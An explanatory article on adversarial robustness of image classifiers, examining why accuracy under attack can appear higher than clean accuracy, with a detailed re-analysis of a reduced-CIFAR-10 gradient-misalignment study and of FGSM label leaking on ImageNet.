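# Adversarial accuracy above clean accuracy on small training sets: real effect or evaluation artefact?

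## Why a worst-case attack cannot raise accuracy

An image classifier is a program that takes the pixels of a picture and returns one label from a fixed list, such as "cat" or "lorry". Engineers fit it to a training set of labelled pictures, then measure it on a separate labelled test set. Its accuracy is the share of test pictures it labels correctly. Much of the research uses MNIST (handwritten digits), CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs in ten classes) and ImageNet (larger photographs in a thousand classes).

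Classifiers that do well on ordinary pictures can fail badly on pictures that someone has deliberately altered slightly. An attack is a procedure for making such alterations. An adversarial example is an altered picture that the classifier gets wrong, although a person would hardly notice the change. Researchers usually report a classifier's accuracy on untouched pictures and on the same pictures after an attack, and the second figure is normally much lower. In *VanillaBench*, Bunzel (2026) collected both figures for 98 CIFAR-10 models trained to resist attack. The models averaged 87.49% on untouched pictures and 53.44% under attack, and even the most resistant fell from 93.6% to 75.28%.

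A few papers report higher accuracy under attack than without it, some of them for models trained on little data. One reported result, for a reduced version of CIFAR-10, is 63% under attack and 53% without. A true worst-case attack on one fixed model cannot raise accuracy, and the proof takes two lines. Explaining a reported case therefore mostly means finding which condition of the proof was not met.

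### Attacks, budgets and defences

An attacker who may change a picture without limit can replace it with a different one, so researchers set a perturbation budget, written ε. The most common, the ℓ∞ budget, caps the change to each pixel value. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020), a public ranking of attack-resistant models, uses ε = 8/255 for CIFAR-10 and 4/255 for ImageNet. Pixel brightness runs from 0 to 255, so a budget of 8/255 lets each value shift by up to eight brightness levels. Researchers choose these budgets so that the correct label should stay the same.

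Most attacks work with the loss, a number L(θ, x, y) that is high when a model with parameters θ gives a low probability to the correct label y of picture x. The gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels, ∇ₓL, shows for each pixel whether brightening it would push the loss up or down. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) introduced in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, reads off the sign of that gradient and moves every pixel by the full budget in the harmful direction:

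x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(θ, x, y))

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) works because small changes to many pixels add up. In a linear model with n inputs and weights of average size m, changing every input by ε shifts the output by εmn, which can be large for a picture with thousands of pixels even when ε is tiny. For logistic regression, a linear model that separates two classes, FGSM finds the worst picture possible when no pixel may change by more than ε. Goodfellow and colleagues trained such a model to tell threes from sevens, and its error rate rose from 1.6% to 99% under attack at ε = 0.25, with pixel values scaled from 0 to 1. A deep network is not linear, so FGSM's single step extrapolates from the gradient at the original picture and may produce one that the network still classifies correctly.

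Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many small steps and recomputes the gradient after each one. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made it the standard tool:

xᵗ⁺¹ = Π( xᵗ + α · sign(∇ₓL(θ, xᵗ, y)) )

Here α is the step size, xᵗ is the picture after t steps, and Π is the projection, which returns any pixel that has changed by more than ε to the edge of the allowed range. The search often starts from a random point inside the budget. Mądry and colleagues restarted it 100,000 times on each of several pictures and found that the final losses clustered tightly, so they conjectured that no other method using only gradients would do much better. This does not hold in general. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, tested a CIFAR-10 network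 that kept 89.48% accuracy against an improved PGD attack with the usual loss, but 0.00% when they changed the loss.

Results like this often come from gradient masking, where a model or its code gives attacks useless gradients, so they fail to find images that the model would misclassify. This can happen unintentionally. If a network is extremely confident, the probability of its chosen label rounds to 1 and the computed gradient rounds to 0, so PGD has no direction to follow. Croce and Hein showed on one such model that dividing the network's raw scores by a constant, which changes none of its decisions, restores the gradients and makes the attack work again.

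An attack's strength also depends on what the attacker knows. In a white-box attack, the attacker has full access to the model under test. In a transfer attack, the attacker computes the altered pictures on another model, the reference network, and applies them to the target. This often works because different networks tend to share weaknesses, but transfer attacks are usually weaker than white-box attacks. The CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues kept 46% accuracy against their strongest white-box attack and more than 64% against transfer attacks.

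The main defence is adversarial training, in which the model learns from attacked pictures that the training program generates afresh as the model changes. Mądry and colleagues write it as a contest between two optimisations, with Δ for the set of allowed changes:

minimise over θ the average of [ max over δ in Δ of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

In the min-max formulation of adversarial training, the attack is the inner maximization and the training is the outer minimization. In practice, an attack such as PGD approximates the inner maximum. In *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) trained on both clean and attacked images, replacing 16 of the 32 images in each batch with attacked versions. Goodfellow and colleagues (2014) found that adversarial training cut the error rate under FGSM on MNIST from 89.4% to 17.9%.

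### Clean, adversarial and robust accuracy

Take a classifier f and n test pictures x₁ to xₙ with correct labels y₁ to yₙ. Write 1[…] for a quantity that equals 1 when the statement in brackets is true and 0 when it is false, and A for an attack that turns each picture into an altered one. Then:

- clean accuracy = average over i of 1[f(xᵢ) = yᵢ]
- adversarial accuracy = average over i of 1[f(A(xᵢ)) = yᵢ]
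- robust accuracy = average over i of ( min over δ in Δ of 1[f(xᵢ + δ) = yᵢ] )

The minimum in the last line is 1 if the classifier is right for every change to that picture allowed by Δ, and 0 otherwise.

Adversarial accuracy depends on the model and the attack, while robust accuracy depends on the model and the budget. Robust accuracy usually can't be computed exactly, because that would mean searching all of Δ, and Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues note that the problem is NP-hard even for networks with a single layer. An attack gives an upper bound on robust accuracy, because every image it causes the model to misclassify proves a weakness, but a better attack might succeed on the images where it failed.

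Papers use these names differently. *Evaluating Adversarial Robustness with Expected Viable Performance* (2023) uses "adversarial accuracy" in the sense given here, whereas *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (2026) uses "robust accuracy" for the share of inputs still correct under one fixed attack. The difference hardly matters when that attack is strong and effective. In the latter paper, an ordinarily trained model got 0 of 10,000 attacked inputs right, and no stronger attack could have lowered that. With a weak attack, the two quantities can differ greatly.

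Even exact robust accuracy takes the worst case for each image and then averages across images. *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries* (2026) points out that a figure of 90% doesn't show which samples are easiest to attack.

### The inequality

Suppose that Δ contains the zero change, as it does whenever the budget has the form "at most ε". Then:

1. For every picture, the minimum over Δ is no larger than the value at δ = 0, which is 1[f(xᵢ) = yᵢ].
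2. Averaging over the same n pictures gives robust accuracy ≤ clean accuracy.

The attacker can always leave a picture unchanged, so the most harmful option is at least as harmful as no attack. This is true for any type of model, however it was trained and however small its training set. It does require that clean and adversarial accuracy be measured on the same model, behaving the same way, on the same pictures with the same labels.

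Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, state the result in terms of errors: robust error is at least as large as natural error for every classifier, with equality at ε = 0. They also split robust error into natural error and "boundary error", which counts points that the model classifies correctly but that an attack can make it misclassify. There is no third term for wrong answers that an attack corrects, since a worst-case attacker would never make such a change.

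The gap between the two accuracies can be almost any size. Zhang and colleagues built a toy problem in which the most accurate classifier has 0% natural error and 100% robust error. In the same problem, a classifier that labels every input "positive" has 50% error on both measures. Its error rates are equal because no attack can change its answer, so equal figures don't necessarily indicate a good model.

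The same reasoning applies to budgets of different sizes. A larger budget allows every perturbation that a smaller one does, so robust accuracy cannot rise as ε grows, and clean accuracy is robust accuracy at ε = 0. Yet measured accuracy often does rise. Kurakin and colleagues attacked an ordinary ImageNet model with a one-step method and found 27.2% accuracy at a budget of 8 brightness levels and 29.5% at 16. The larger budget cannot have made the model safer; the longer single step overshot more of the images that the model would misclassify. An adversarial accuracy above the clean one breaks the same rule, with ε = 0 as the smaller budget.

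### Gains and losses

An actual attack can do two things to a picture that matter for the score. It can turn a right answer wrong (a loss) or a wrong answer right (a gain). Counting both as shares of the test set gives an identity that holds for any attack whatever:

adversarial accuracy = clean accuracy − losses + gains

The reversed ordering appears exactly when gains exceed losses. Here are 100 invented pictures:

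| | Right after the attack | Wrong after the attack | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right before the attack | 45 | 15 | 60 |
| Wrong before the attack | 22 | 18 | 40 |
| Total | 67 | 33 | 100 |

Clean accuracy is 60%. For every 100 pictures, the attack makes 15 correct predictions wrong and 22 wrong predictions right, so adversarial accuracy is 60 − 15 + 22 = 67%. Those 15 are a quarter of the pictures the model had classified correctly, but a paper that reported only the two accuracies would make the model seem to improve under attack.

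If a picture counts as correct only when the model is right on both the clean and the attacked version, the 22 gains no longer count and the figure falls to 45%. No attack can then raise accuracy above the clean level, because the attacker can in effect again choose to do nothing. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) recommends a more general rule for evaluations that use several attacks, which counts a picture as a failure if the model misclassifies it under any of them. Adding "leave the picture alone" to the list of attacks gives the rule above.

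AutoAttack, Croce and Hein's widely used set of four attacks, starts from the images that the classifier gets right and removes each one as soon as any attack succeeds, so the accuracy it reports cannot exceed clean accuracy. Torchattacks, another widely used library, includes an attack that runs only on correctly classified points. A hand-written evaluation loop that attacks every point and counts the correct answers lacks this protection, and it is probably the more natural loop to write.

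A reader cannot work out the number of losses from the two totals alone. With 60% clean and 67% adversarial accuracy, the attack might have caused 7 gains and no losses, leaving 60% of the pictures right both times, or 40 gains and 33 losses, leaving 27%. Dropping the initially wrong pictures from the test set gives a different figure again, 45 out of 60, or 75%. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues observe that papers differ on whether an adversarial example must start from a correctly classified input, so a reader has to check the denominator. Even the 45% is only an upper bound on robust accuracy, because a better attack might break most of those 45 pictures as well.

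### Where a reversed ordering can come from

If a paper reports adversarial accuracy above clean accuracy, then at least one condition of the proof does not hold or the authors copied the numbers incorrectly.

- **The attack is not worst-case.** FGSM cannot leave a picture alone: it moves every pixel that has a non-zero gradient by the full ε, even when the model is already wrong and any movement might help it. Kurakin and colleagues speak of a "candidate" adversarial image for this reason, since the output of an attack need not fool anything. Random changes can help too, and Goodfellow and colleagues remark that noise in many cases lowers the loss. Masked gradients, too few steps, a poorly matched reference network and plain bugs all belong here, as does any rule that forces the attacker to change the picture.
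- **The two figures come from different test points.** Attacks are slow, so researchers sometimes run them on a subset. Croce and Hein note that some of the published figures they re-examined came from only part of the test set. With two independent samples of 1,000 pictures and a true accuracy near 50%, chance alone gives the difference a standard error of about 2.2 percentage points. A gap of three points could easily be luck; a gap of ten could not, unless one sample was easier than the other. Differences in the labels have the same effect.
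- **The model behaves differently in the two runs.** Some classifiers include randomness and may answer differently on the same picture twice. In nine randomised models that Croce and Hein tested, clean accuracy varied between runs with a standard deviation of 0.6 points or less, so this source is usually small. A model accidentally left in training mode for one of the runs is a more serious matter, because some network layers then compute different outputs, and so is a preprocessing step that only one of the runs includes.
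- **The figures belong to different models.** A paper may set the attacked accuracy of an adversarially trained model beside the clean accuracy of an ordinary one. No theorem forbids the first from being higher. With few training examples it is even plausible, since Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, found that adversarial training can then improve clean accuracy as well.
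- **There is a reporting error**, such as swapped columns or an error rate printed as an accuracy.

The first of these has a less obvious form, in which the attack raises the loss as intended but accuracy rises too. The usual loss, cross-entropy, depends only on the probability the model gives the correct label. Suppose a model misclassifies a picture of a cat, giving 30% to "cat" and 40% to "dog". An attack lowers "cat" to 28%, but it also lowers "dog" to 20% and spreads the rest evenly over the other eight classes. The loss has risen, yet the model now answers "cat". An attack is worst-case in the sense of the proof only if its objective is to make the model answer wrongly, and high loss is generally a good proxy for that.

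*Cutting through buggy adversarial example defenses* (Carlini, 2024) lists higher accuracy under attack among the claims that are "impossible for any correct evaluation". This is right for claims of robustness, but it would be too strong if applied to every such result, because a correctly implemented FGSM attack can increase the number of images a model classifies correctly.

This is why asking whether an effect is "real" or an "artefact" tends to confuse whether the perturbation helped the model with whether the model resists an attacker. If FGSM were run with the sign flipped, so that each pixel moved in the direction that lowers the loss, accuracy would probably rise a good deal. The rise would be real in the sense that anyone could repeat it and the changes would help the model on those pictures. But the flipped attack needs the correct label to compute its changes, which nobody has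 when the model is in use, and the same model might get every picture wrong when the sign is put back. By the inequality, a model with 60% clean accuracy has at most 60% robust accuracy, so the extra seven points in the invented example don't count as robust accuracy.

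## A reduced CIFAR-10 set: 63% under attack, 53% without

Operiano, Pora and colleagues (2021) report the figures of 63% and 53% in *Evolving Architectures with Gradient Misalignment toward Low Adversarial Transferability*. They wanted a classifier that stays accurate under transfer attacks. They trained classifiers whose loss gradients point away from those of one chosen reference network, and searched for architectures (arrangements of layers) that make this easier. With the full CIFAR-10 training set, every classifier was less accurate under attack than without it. With a fifth of the training pictures, three of the four classifiers trained this way were more accurate under attack.

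### The training method and the search

The training loss has two parts. One is the usual cross-entropy. The other is the gradient misalignment loss, which compares the network in training, f_c, with a finished and frozen reference network, f_r. For each training picture x with label y, take the gradient of each network's loss with respect to the pixels:

g_c = ∇ₓℓ(f_c(x), y) and g_r = ∇ₓℓ(f_r(x), y)

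L_GM = average over the training set of (g_c · g_r) / (‖g_c‖ ‖g_r‖)

The fraction is the cosine of the angle between the two gradients. It is +1 when they point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they are opposite. The total loss is L_CE + λ L_GM, where λ sets the weight of L_GM. If λ is too large, the network learns too little from the labels, and if it is too small, the gradients stay aligned, so Operiano and colleagues adjusted λ for each dataset.

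Their search for architectures was a form of neuroevolution, which imitates natural selection. It started from four or five randomly designed networks and ran for 50 generations. In each generation every network produced two children through four or five random changes, such as adding, editing or deleting a block of layers. The researchers trained each child with the misalignment loss for 20 epochs (passes through the training data), and for five more epochs after every ten generations. They then compared the child with the existing network most similar to it in design, judging similarity by how many blocks of each of five types the two contained. The child took the older network's place if it had the higher fitness:

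fitness = min(clean accuracy, adversarial accuracy)

Taking the minimum prevents a network from scoring well by giving up one accuracy for the other. After the last generation, the researchers trained the surviving networks for another 1,000 epochs and reported the top two.

For the reduced experiment, they cut CIFAR-10 to 10,000 training images and 1,000 test images, divided equally among the ten classes. They also replaced the reference network they had used with the full data, a standard 34-layer network called ResNet-34, because they judged that so little data could not train a network that deep. The replacement was a small hand-built network with three convolutional blocks, three blocks that join the outputs of earlier ones, and two fully connected blocks. They used a second small hand-built network as another comparison.

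In both experiments they attacked every test image with PGD under an ℓ∞ budget, using the reference network's gradients, and then tested all the networks on the same attacked images. This is a white-box attack on the reference network and a transfer attack on the rest.

| Network | Full data, clean | Full data, attacked | Reduced data, clean | Reduced data, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference network, ordinary training | 78.40% | 23.10% | 50.00% | 8.80% |
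| Reference architecture, misalignment training | 80.82% | 42.90% | 53.40% | 63.06% |
| Second hand-built network, misalignment training | – | – | 55.40% | 43.32% |
| Evolved network 1, misalignment training | 81.09% | 54.12% | 57.80% | 63.17% |
| Evolved network 2, misalignment training | 80.62% | 53.27% | 56.20% | 63.56% |

The second row is the most useful because it involves no architecture search. This network, the misaligned copy, has the same layers as the reference network, and the researchers trained it from scratch with the misalignment loss. On the reduced data, its accuracy rose 9.66 points under attack, more than that of either evolved network. Operiano and colleagues call the result counter-intuitive. They consider it "specific to reduced datasets" because it did not appear with the full data, but they don't explain it further.

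### How an attack on one network can help another

A likely mechanism follows almost directly from the training loss. Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2018), in *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?*, worked out what a small transfer attack does to its target. If δ is a small change to the picture, the target's loss changes by about δ · g_c. Suppose the budget limits the Euclidean length of δ to ε. The most harmful small step against the reference network then has length ε and follows the reference gradient, so δ = ε g_r / ‖g_r‖. Substituting this gives:

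change in the target's loss ≈ ε (g_r · g_c) / ‖g_r‖ = ε ‖g_c‖ cos(g_r, g_c)

A white-box attack of the same size would raise the target's loss by ε ‖g_c‖, so the cosine is the fraction of that increase that the transferred attack achieves. Demontis and colleagues use this to explain why attacks transfer well between networks with similar gradients. The formula also holds for negative cosines. At a cosine of −0.5, the attack lowers the target's loss by half as much as a white-box attack would raise it.

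The misalignment loss is the average of this cosine over the training pictures. Pushing it below zero trains a network to do better on pictures perturbed to attack the reference network. For the study's ℓ∞ budget, the step is ε · sign(g_r), and the change in loss is about ε times the sum of g_c,ᵢ · sign(g_r,ᵢ) over all pixels i. This sum is always negative when the gradients are exactly opposite and usually negative when they are roughly opposite.

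Standard PGD raises the loss on the correct label, so the attacker has to know that label. If the same perturbation lowers another network's loss, that network gives the correct label a higher probability. The perturbation thus carries information about the correct label, much as in label leaking, where a network learns to infer the label from the perturbation.

A small linear example shows the whole effect. Each "picture" has two pixels, measured as differences from mid-grey. The first pixel is informative about the class and the second is not. Two linear classifiers both answer "positive" when their score is above zero:

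- reference: r(x) = x₁ + 2x₂
- target: c(x) = x₁ − 2x₂

Both use the first pixel correctly, but their weights on the second have opposite signs. The cosine between their loss gradients is (1·1 − 2·2)/5 = −0.6. Suppose the pictures A = (0.3, 0.2) and B = (0.3, 0.1) both have the correct label "positive", and an attack can change each pixel by at most ε = 0.25. The strongest attack on the reference lowers both pixels by 0.25.

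| | Reference score, A | Reference score, B | Target score, A | Target score, B | Target accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 0.70 | 0.50 | −0.10 | 0.10 | 50% |
| Attack computed on the reference | −0.05 | −0.25 | 0.15 | 0.35 | 100% |
| Same attack with its sign reversed | 1.45 | 1.25 | −0.35 | −0.15 | 0% |
| Attack computed on the target | 0.95 | 0.75 | −0.85 | −0.65 | 0% |

The attack computed on the reference makes the reference misclassify both pictures and the target classify both correctly. The attack's code is correct, and the attack is the strongest possible one against the reference. The target is not robust at all, since an attack computed on it makes it misclassify both pictures. An attacker who has only the reference can cause the same errors by reversing the sign of the perturbation.

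Two accurate linear classifiers cannot have fully opposite gradients, because one would rank all pictures in the reverse order of the other. A deep network's gradient at a picture only describes how the loss changes close to that picture, so two deep networks can give it the same label and still have opposite gradients there.

### Did the gradients really point in opposite directions?

Operiano and colleagues did not test this mechanism, so it remains an inference. They report no cosines for the finished networks. They do show maps for a picture from the full-data experiment, where the networks showed no reversed ordering. The maps were made with integrated gradients, a method that scores each pixel's contribution to a prediction. In several regions, the misaligned networks' maps have the opposite sign to the reference network's map. The total distance from the reference map is 0.687 for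 the misaligned copy and 1.297 for the evolved network.

The full-data transfer results suggest that the misaligned copy's gradients only weakly opposed the reference network's. The researchers also attacked the full-data networks with pictures computed on four other standard architectures. The misaligned copy scored between 47.40% and 52.48% on those attacks, and 42.90% on attacks from its reference network. If its gradients on test pictures had mostly opposed the reference network's, attacks from that network should have been the least harmful of the five, but they were the most harmful.

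*Orthogonal Deep Models As Defense Against Black-Box Attacks* (Jalwana, Akhtar and colleagues, 2020) gives a further reason for caution. Its networks were trained with nearly the same loss, also against a frozen reference network, and the paper did report the cosine between the gradients. On CIFAR-10 with the VGG-11 architecture, two ordinarily trained networks had an average cosine of 0.38, and the additional loss brought it down to 0.007. For two ResNets it fell from about 0.13 and 0.15 to 0.002 and 0.003. In an ImageNet experiment it fell from 0.52 to 0.002 when the additional loss had its highest weight. The gradients ended up at right angles, although the loss as written would have been lower still at negative cosines. At a cosine of zero, an attack on the reference network should to first order neither harm nor help the target.

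A cosine of zero can hardly explain a rise of almost ten points. If the mechanism is right, the small networks of Operiano and colleagues must have reached clearly negative cosines on many test pictures, at least among those the networks originally misclassified. This would be easy to check with the trained networks. Jalwana and colleagues could not have seen adversarial accuracy exceed clean accuracy, because they attacked only pictures that the networks classified correctly. They did this to keep existing errors out of their fooling rates, but it also excluded every picture on which an attack could have raised accuracy.

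The idea of opposed gradients is older still. In *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Ensembles with Diversity Training*, Kariyappa and Qureshi (2019) trained ensembles, groups of networks that decide together, and penalised similar gradients among the members. They name −1 as the ideal cosine for a pair, but their ensembles had five members, and five directions cannot all be opposite to one another, so the largest pairwise cosine cannot fall below −0.25. Their CIFAR-10 ensemble of small convolutional networks scored 82.4% on clean pictures and between 35.0% and 56.0% under five transfer attacks at the smaller of two budgets. Attacks should not raise accuracy in this set-up, because the attacker used a separately trained ensemble and the defenders had opposed their members' gradients only to each other. In the 2021 study, the attacker used the same network that the misalignment loss had trained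 against.

### Counting gains and losses

On the reduced test set, the misaligned copy classified 534 of the 1,000 clean pictures correctly. Under attack, it classified 63.06% correctly, or about 631. The attack must therefore have corrected at least 97 of the 466 initial errors, and more if it also caused new ones.

Operiano and colleagues do not report the number of losses, but they do report a similar measurement, the fooling rate, computed only on pictures that both the reference network and the tested network classified correctly before the attack. For the misaligned copy, the rate is 17.42% under the ℓ∞ PGD attack, 36.04% under PGD with a Euclidean budget and 69.07% under FGSM. These rates match 58, 120 and 230 pictures out of 333, so both networks probably classified 333 pictures correctly before the attack. That would leave 201 that the misaligned copy got right and the reference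 network got wrong.

Suppose that the 17.42% rate held for all 534 correct pictures. The attack then caused about 93 losses, and to reach 631 it must have caused about 190 gains. The same estimate for the other networks gives:

| Reduced data, misalignment training | Estimated losses | Estimated gains | Right both before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misaligned copy | 93 | 190 | 44% |
| Second hand-built network | 168 | 47 | 39% |
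| Evolved network 1 | 93 | 147 | 48% |
| Evolved network 2 | 105 | 179 | 46% |

Under the worst-case scoring in the last column, the misaligned copy's accuracy falls from 53% to about 44%, and adversarial accuracy no longer exceeds clean accuracy for any of the three networks where it had. The 44% is still only an upper bound on robust accuracy.

Could the surplus of gains be luck? Because the clean and attacked figures come from the same pictures, the right tool is a paired test. McNemar's test ignores every picture whose status stays the same and asks whether the others split evenly between gains and losses. If an attack were equally likely to correct a picture as to spoil one, the difference between the two counts would have a standard deviation of about the square root of their sum:

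z = (190 − 93) / √(190 + 93) ≈ 5.8

Chance alone would produce a value this far from zero about once in a hundred million tries. The conclusion doesn't depend much on the assumed loss rate. If the attack had spoiled all 201 pictures that the fooling rate leaves out, there would have been 259 losses and 356 gains, and z would still be 3.9. Sampling noise in the choice of test pictures is therefore not the cause. The test does not cover variation between training runs, and a second misaligned copy trained from a different random start might show a larger or smaller effect. But a freak training run is unlikely to explain the reversal, because three differently built networks all showed it.

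The attacked accuracies of 63.06%, 43.32%, 63.17% and 63.56% cannot be whole counts out of 1,000 pictures, although all the clean accuracies in that experiment are. The researchers must have averaged the attacked figures or counted them differently. Averaging over ten runs of a randomised attack would produce such numbers, as would averaging over batches, because the study used batches of 128, which split 1,000 pictures into seven full batches and one of 104. Either would be harmless, since batch averaging would typically shift the result by a few tenths of a point at most. It would be more serious if the attacked figure covered a different set of pictures. For the misaligned copy, 63.06% equals 210 out of 333, and 333 is the number of pictures that both networks got right. But the corresponding subsets for the second hand-built network and the first evolved one cannot produce their reported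 figures, so this is probably a coincidence.

Another comparison in the paper gives only weak support for the gains. Operiano and colleagues attacked the 500 pictures that the reference network had classified correctly and reported a fooling rate of 22.80% for the misaligned copy. If this is the share it misclassified, it got 386 of the attacked pictures right, compared with 333 of the same pictures before the attack. But the same arithmetic implies that the attack corrected 107 of the second hand-built network's 110 errors, which is not believable for a network whose overall accuracy fell by 12 points. The two sets of fooling rates probably come from different runs or settings.

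### Perturbations that help on purpose

Correcting 190 of 466 errors is modest compared with what small changes can do when they are designed to help. In *With False Friends Like These, Who Can Notice Mistakes?*, Tao, Feng and colleagues (2020) ran PGD in reverse, so that each step lowered the loss on the correct label. They call the results hypocritical examples, meaning pictures that a model misclassifies until a small change makes it classify them correctly. With the usual CIFAR-10 budget of 8/255, the accuracy of an ordinary ResNet-18 rose from 94.4% on clean pictures to 100%. A network trained on mostly random labels, which was no better than guessing at 9.8%, also reached 100%. A simple untrained network went from 8.56% to 99.56%.

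The ordinary ResNet-18 scored 0.00% when the same researchers used the same perturbation budget to attack it. Both results occur because the network's answers depend heavily on tiny changes in the pixels, so a large rise under a helpful perturbation is better evidence of fragility than of robustness. Adversarial training reduces both effects. A ResNet-18 trained against PGD scored 84.08% on clean pictures, 51.98% under attack and 96.92% with helpful changes, which still corrected about four fifths of its errors.

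Tao and colleagues warn of a security problem: a supplier could add helpful changes to the test images so that a poor model passes inspection. They left open whether the changes would transfer from one model to another. The reduced CIFAR-10 result may be an unplanned example of such transfer. The changes would come from the reference network, and the misalignment loss would explain why they help. In *Unadversarial Examples*, Salman, Ilyas and colleagues (2020) used the same sensitivity to design objects that vision systems recognise more easily, and tested them in simulated robotics and in the real world.

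### Is the small training set responsible?

A small training set is clearly not enough to produce the effect, although the contrast between the two experiments is the basis for attributing it to reduced datasets. The second hand-built network learned from the same 10,000 pictures with the same kind of loss, and its accuracy fell from 55.40% to 43.32% under attack. Operiano and colleagues also retrained the misaligned copy and an evolved network on equally small versions of three simple greyscale datasets, MNIST, Fashion-MNIST (clothing) and KMNIST (Japanese characters). In none of the six results was accuracy higher under attack than without.

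| Reduced dataset | Misaligned copy, clean | Misaligned copy, attacked | Evolved network, clean | Evolved network, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 92.30% | 77.00% | 89.10% | 84.50% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 85.90% | 82.90% | 87.00% | 81.90% |
| KMNIST | 86.80% | 83.50% | 86.60% | 83.70% |

These three sets are less damaging to the proposed mechanism than they look. Let a be the clean accuracy, l the share of correct pictures that the attack spoils and g the share of wrong pictures that it corrects. Gains exceed losses when g(1 − a) is greater than l·a, which means when

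a < g / (g + l)

On reduced CIFAR-10, the estimates for the misaligned copy are l = 17.4% and g = 190/466, or about 41%, so the limit is a clean accuracy of roughly 70%. Every network in the table is well above that, with so few errors to correct that an attack with the same l and g would have lowered all six accuracies. A small training set could then matter indirectly, by making the classifier inaccurate enough for gains to outnumber losses.

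Having fewer errors to correct can't be the whole difference between the two CIFAR-10 experiments, because the attack also did much more harm to the full-data network. With the full data, the misaligned copy had a clean accuracy of 80.82%, also above the limit, so we would expect some fall under attack. But at the rates from the reduced set it would have scored about 75%, and it scored 42.90%. It lost at least 38 percentage points, or 47% of the pictures it had classified correctly, compared with an estimated 17% on the reduced set.

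The size of the training set is only one possible explanation for the rest, because the researchers also changed the reference network. Demontis and colleagues found that simpler models tend to have more regular loss surfaces than complex models, and that these surfaces vary less when the training data change. The gradients of a small reference network may therefore be easier for the misaligned copy to oppose consistently, including on pictures that neither network saw in training. With a ResNet-34 as the reference, the copy might learn to oppose the gradients on the training pictures but not on the test pictures. This explanation is speculative, but it fits the results at least as well as one based on the amount of data. Training the small architecture on all 50,000 pictures would help to separate the two.

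The architecture search selected networks by their clean and adversarial accuracy on the test set, comparing 400 to 500 child networks on the same pictures over 50 generations. An accuracy measured on 1,000 pictures has a standard error of about 1.6 points, so choosing the best of several hundred networks will inflate their scores somewhat. This does not explain why adversarial accuracy was higher than clean accuracy, since the misaligned copy went through no search and had the largest gap. The fitness function did not favour the gap either. It used the lower of the two accuracies, so once adversarial accuracy exceeded clean accuracy, raising it further did not improve fitness.

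No one appears to have published a replication of the reduced-data experiment. Later work on opposed gradients has mostly continued to focus on ensembles. *Defending Adversarial Examples by Negative Correlation Ensemble* (2022) again adds the cosine between members' gradients to the training loss, and *LOTOS* (2024) describes later work that combines such methods with smoother loss functions and with adversarial training.

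### What the misaligned networks can withstand

Operiano and colleagues report that their method does better than adversarial training. On the reduced data, attacks from the reference network fooled two adversarially trained versions of the reference architecture on 51.00% and 43.80% of the images, but an evolved network on only 22.40%. The comparison heavily favours misalignment, because the attacks came from the one network whose gradients the evolved network had learned to oppose, whereas adversarial training prepares a network for attacks computed on itself. The paper contains no white-box attack on any misaligned network, so its results cannot show which method gives higher robust accuracy.

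The study's own FGSM results show how narrow the protection is. FGSM at the original budget was too weak to separate the networks, so the researchers raised the budget and accepted more visible changes to the pictures. The attack still came from the same reference network, and it fooled the misaligned copy on 230 of the 333 pictures that both networks had classified correctly. Even if it failed on all 201 of the other pictures that the copy had classified correctly, the copy's robust accuracy at that budget could be no higher than 30.4%.

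A larger step can undo the benefit of opposed gradients because the first-order estimate only holds close to the original picture. *TRS* (2021), a theoretical study of transfer between models, shows that gradients at right angles do not ensure low transfer unless the models are also smooth. It calls a loss β-smooth if its gradient changes by at most β times the distance moved. For such a loss, standard calculus gives a limit on the effect of a step of length ε along the reference gradient:

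change in the target's loss ≤ ε ‖g_c‖ cos(g_r, g_c) + βε²/2

When the cosine is negative, the first term is a benefit that grows in proportion to ε, while the second may do harm that grows with ε². If the cosine is −k, the step is certain to help only while ε is below 2k‖g_c‖/β. The gradients of ordinary networks change sharply, so β is large and this range may be very short. PGD can follow the curve of the reference network's loss, but the misalignment loss does not control the angle between the gradients away from the training images.

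If the proposed mechanism is correct, an attacker would not even need a larger budget. Reversing the sign of the change, as in the linear example, should turn most of the accuracy gain into a loss, and the attacker would need only the reference network. Nobody seems to have tried this on the misaligned networks. A steep fall in accuracy would confirm that the gradients are opposed and show that the 63% depended on the attacker moving in the wrong direction.

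## Single-step attacks that give the label away

In the reduced CIFAR-10 study, the attacker computed the changes on a different network from the one under test. A network can also score higher on altered pictures than on clean ones under a correctly coded white-box attack, if it was trained on pictures altered by FGSM and is tested with FGSM again. FGSM uses the correct label to compute its step, and the step leaves a trace of that label in the pixels. Kurakin and colleagues called this label leaking. They found it on ImageNet, which has more than a million training pictures, so it does not require a small training set.

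### The ImageNet result

Kurakin and colleagues trained Inception v3, a large convolutional network, for 150,000 steps on a mixture of clean and attacked pictures. They used FGSM to train and test one network. For another, they used a method that takes a single step towards the class to which the network assigns the lowest probability, and so never uses the correct label. They tested on ImageNet's 50,000 validation pictures, and the budgets are in brightness levels.

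| Attack used in training and testing | Clean | ε = 2 | ε = 4 | ε = 8 | ε = 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 76.6% | 86.2% | 87.6% | 88.7% | 87.0% |
| One step towards the least likely class | 77.3% | 72.8% | 73.1% | 73.4% | 72.0% |

At ε = 8, FGSM raised accuracy by 12.1 points. The network classified about 6,050 more pictures correctly under attack than without it, so the attack corrected more than half of its 11,700 original errors. Chance cannot explain this, because accuracy measured on 50,000 pictures has a standard error of about 0.2 points. The other network lost 3.9 points at the same ε.

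Kurakin and colleagues consider a label leaked if the network classifies a picture correctly after an attack that used the correct label, but misclassifies the same picture after a corresponding attack that did not. This differs from a gain in accuracy, which is measured by comparing the attacked picture with the clean one.

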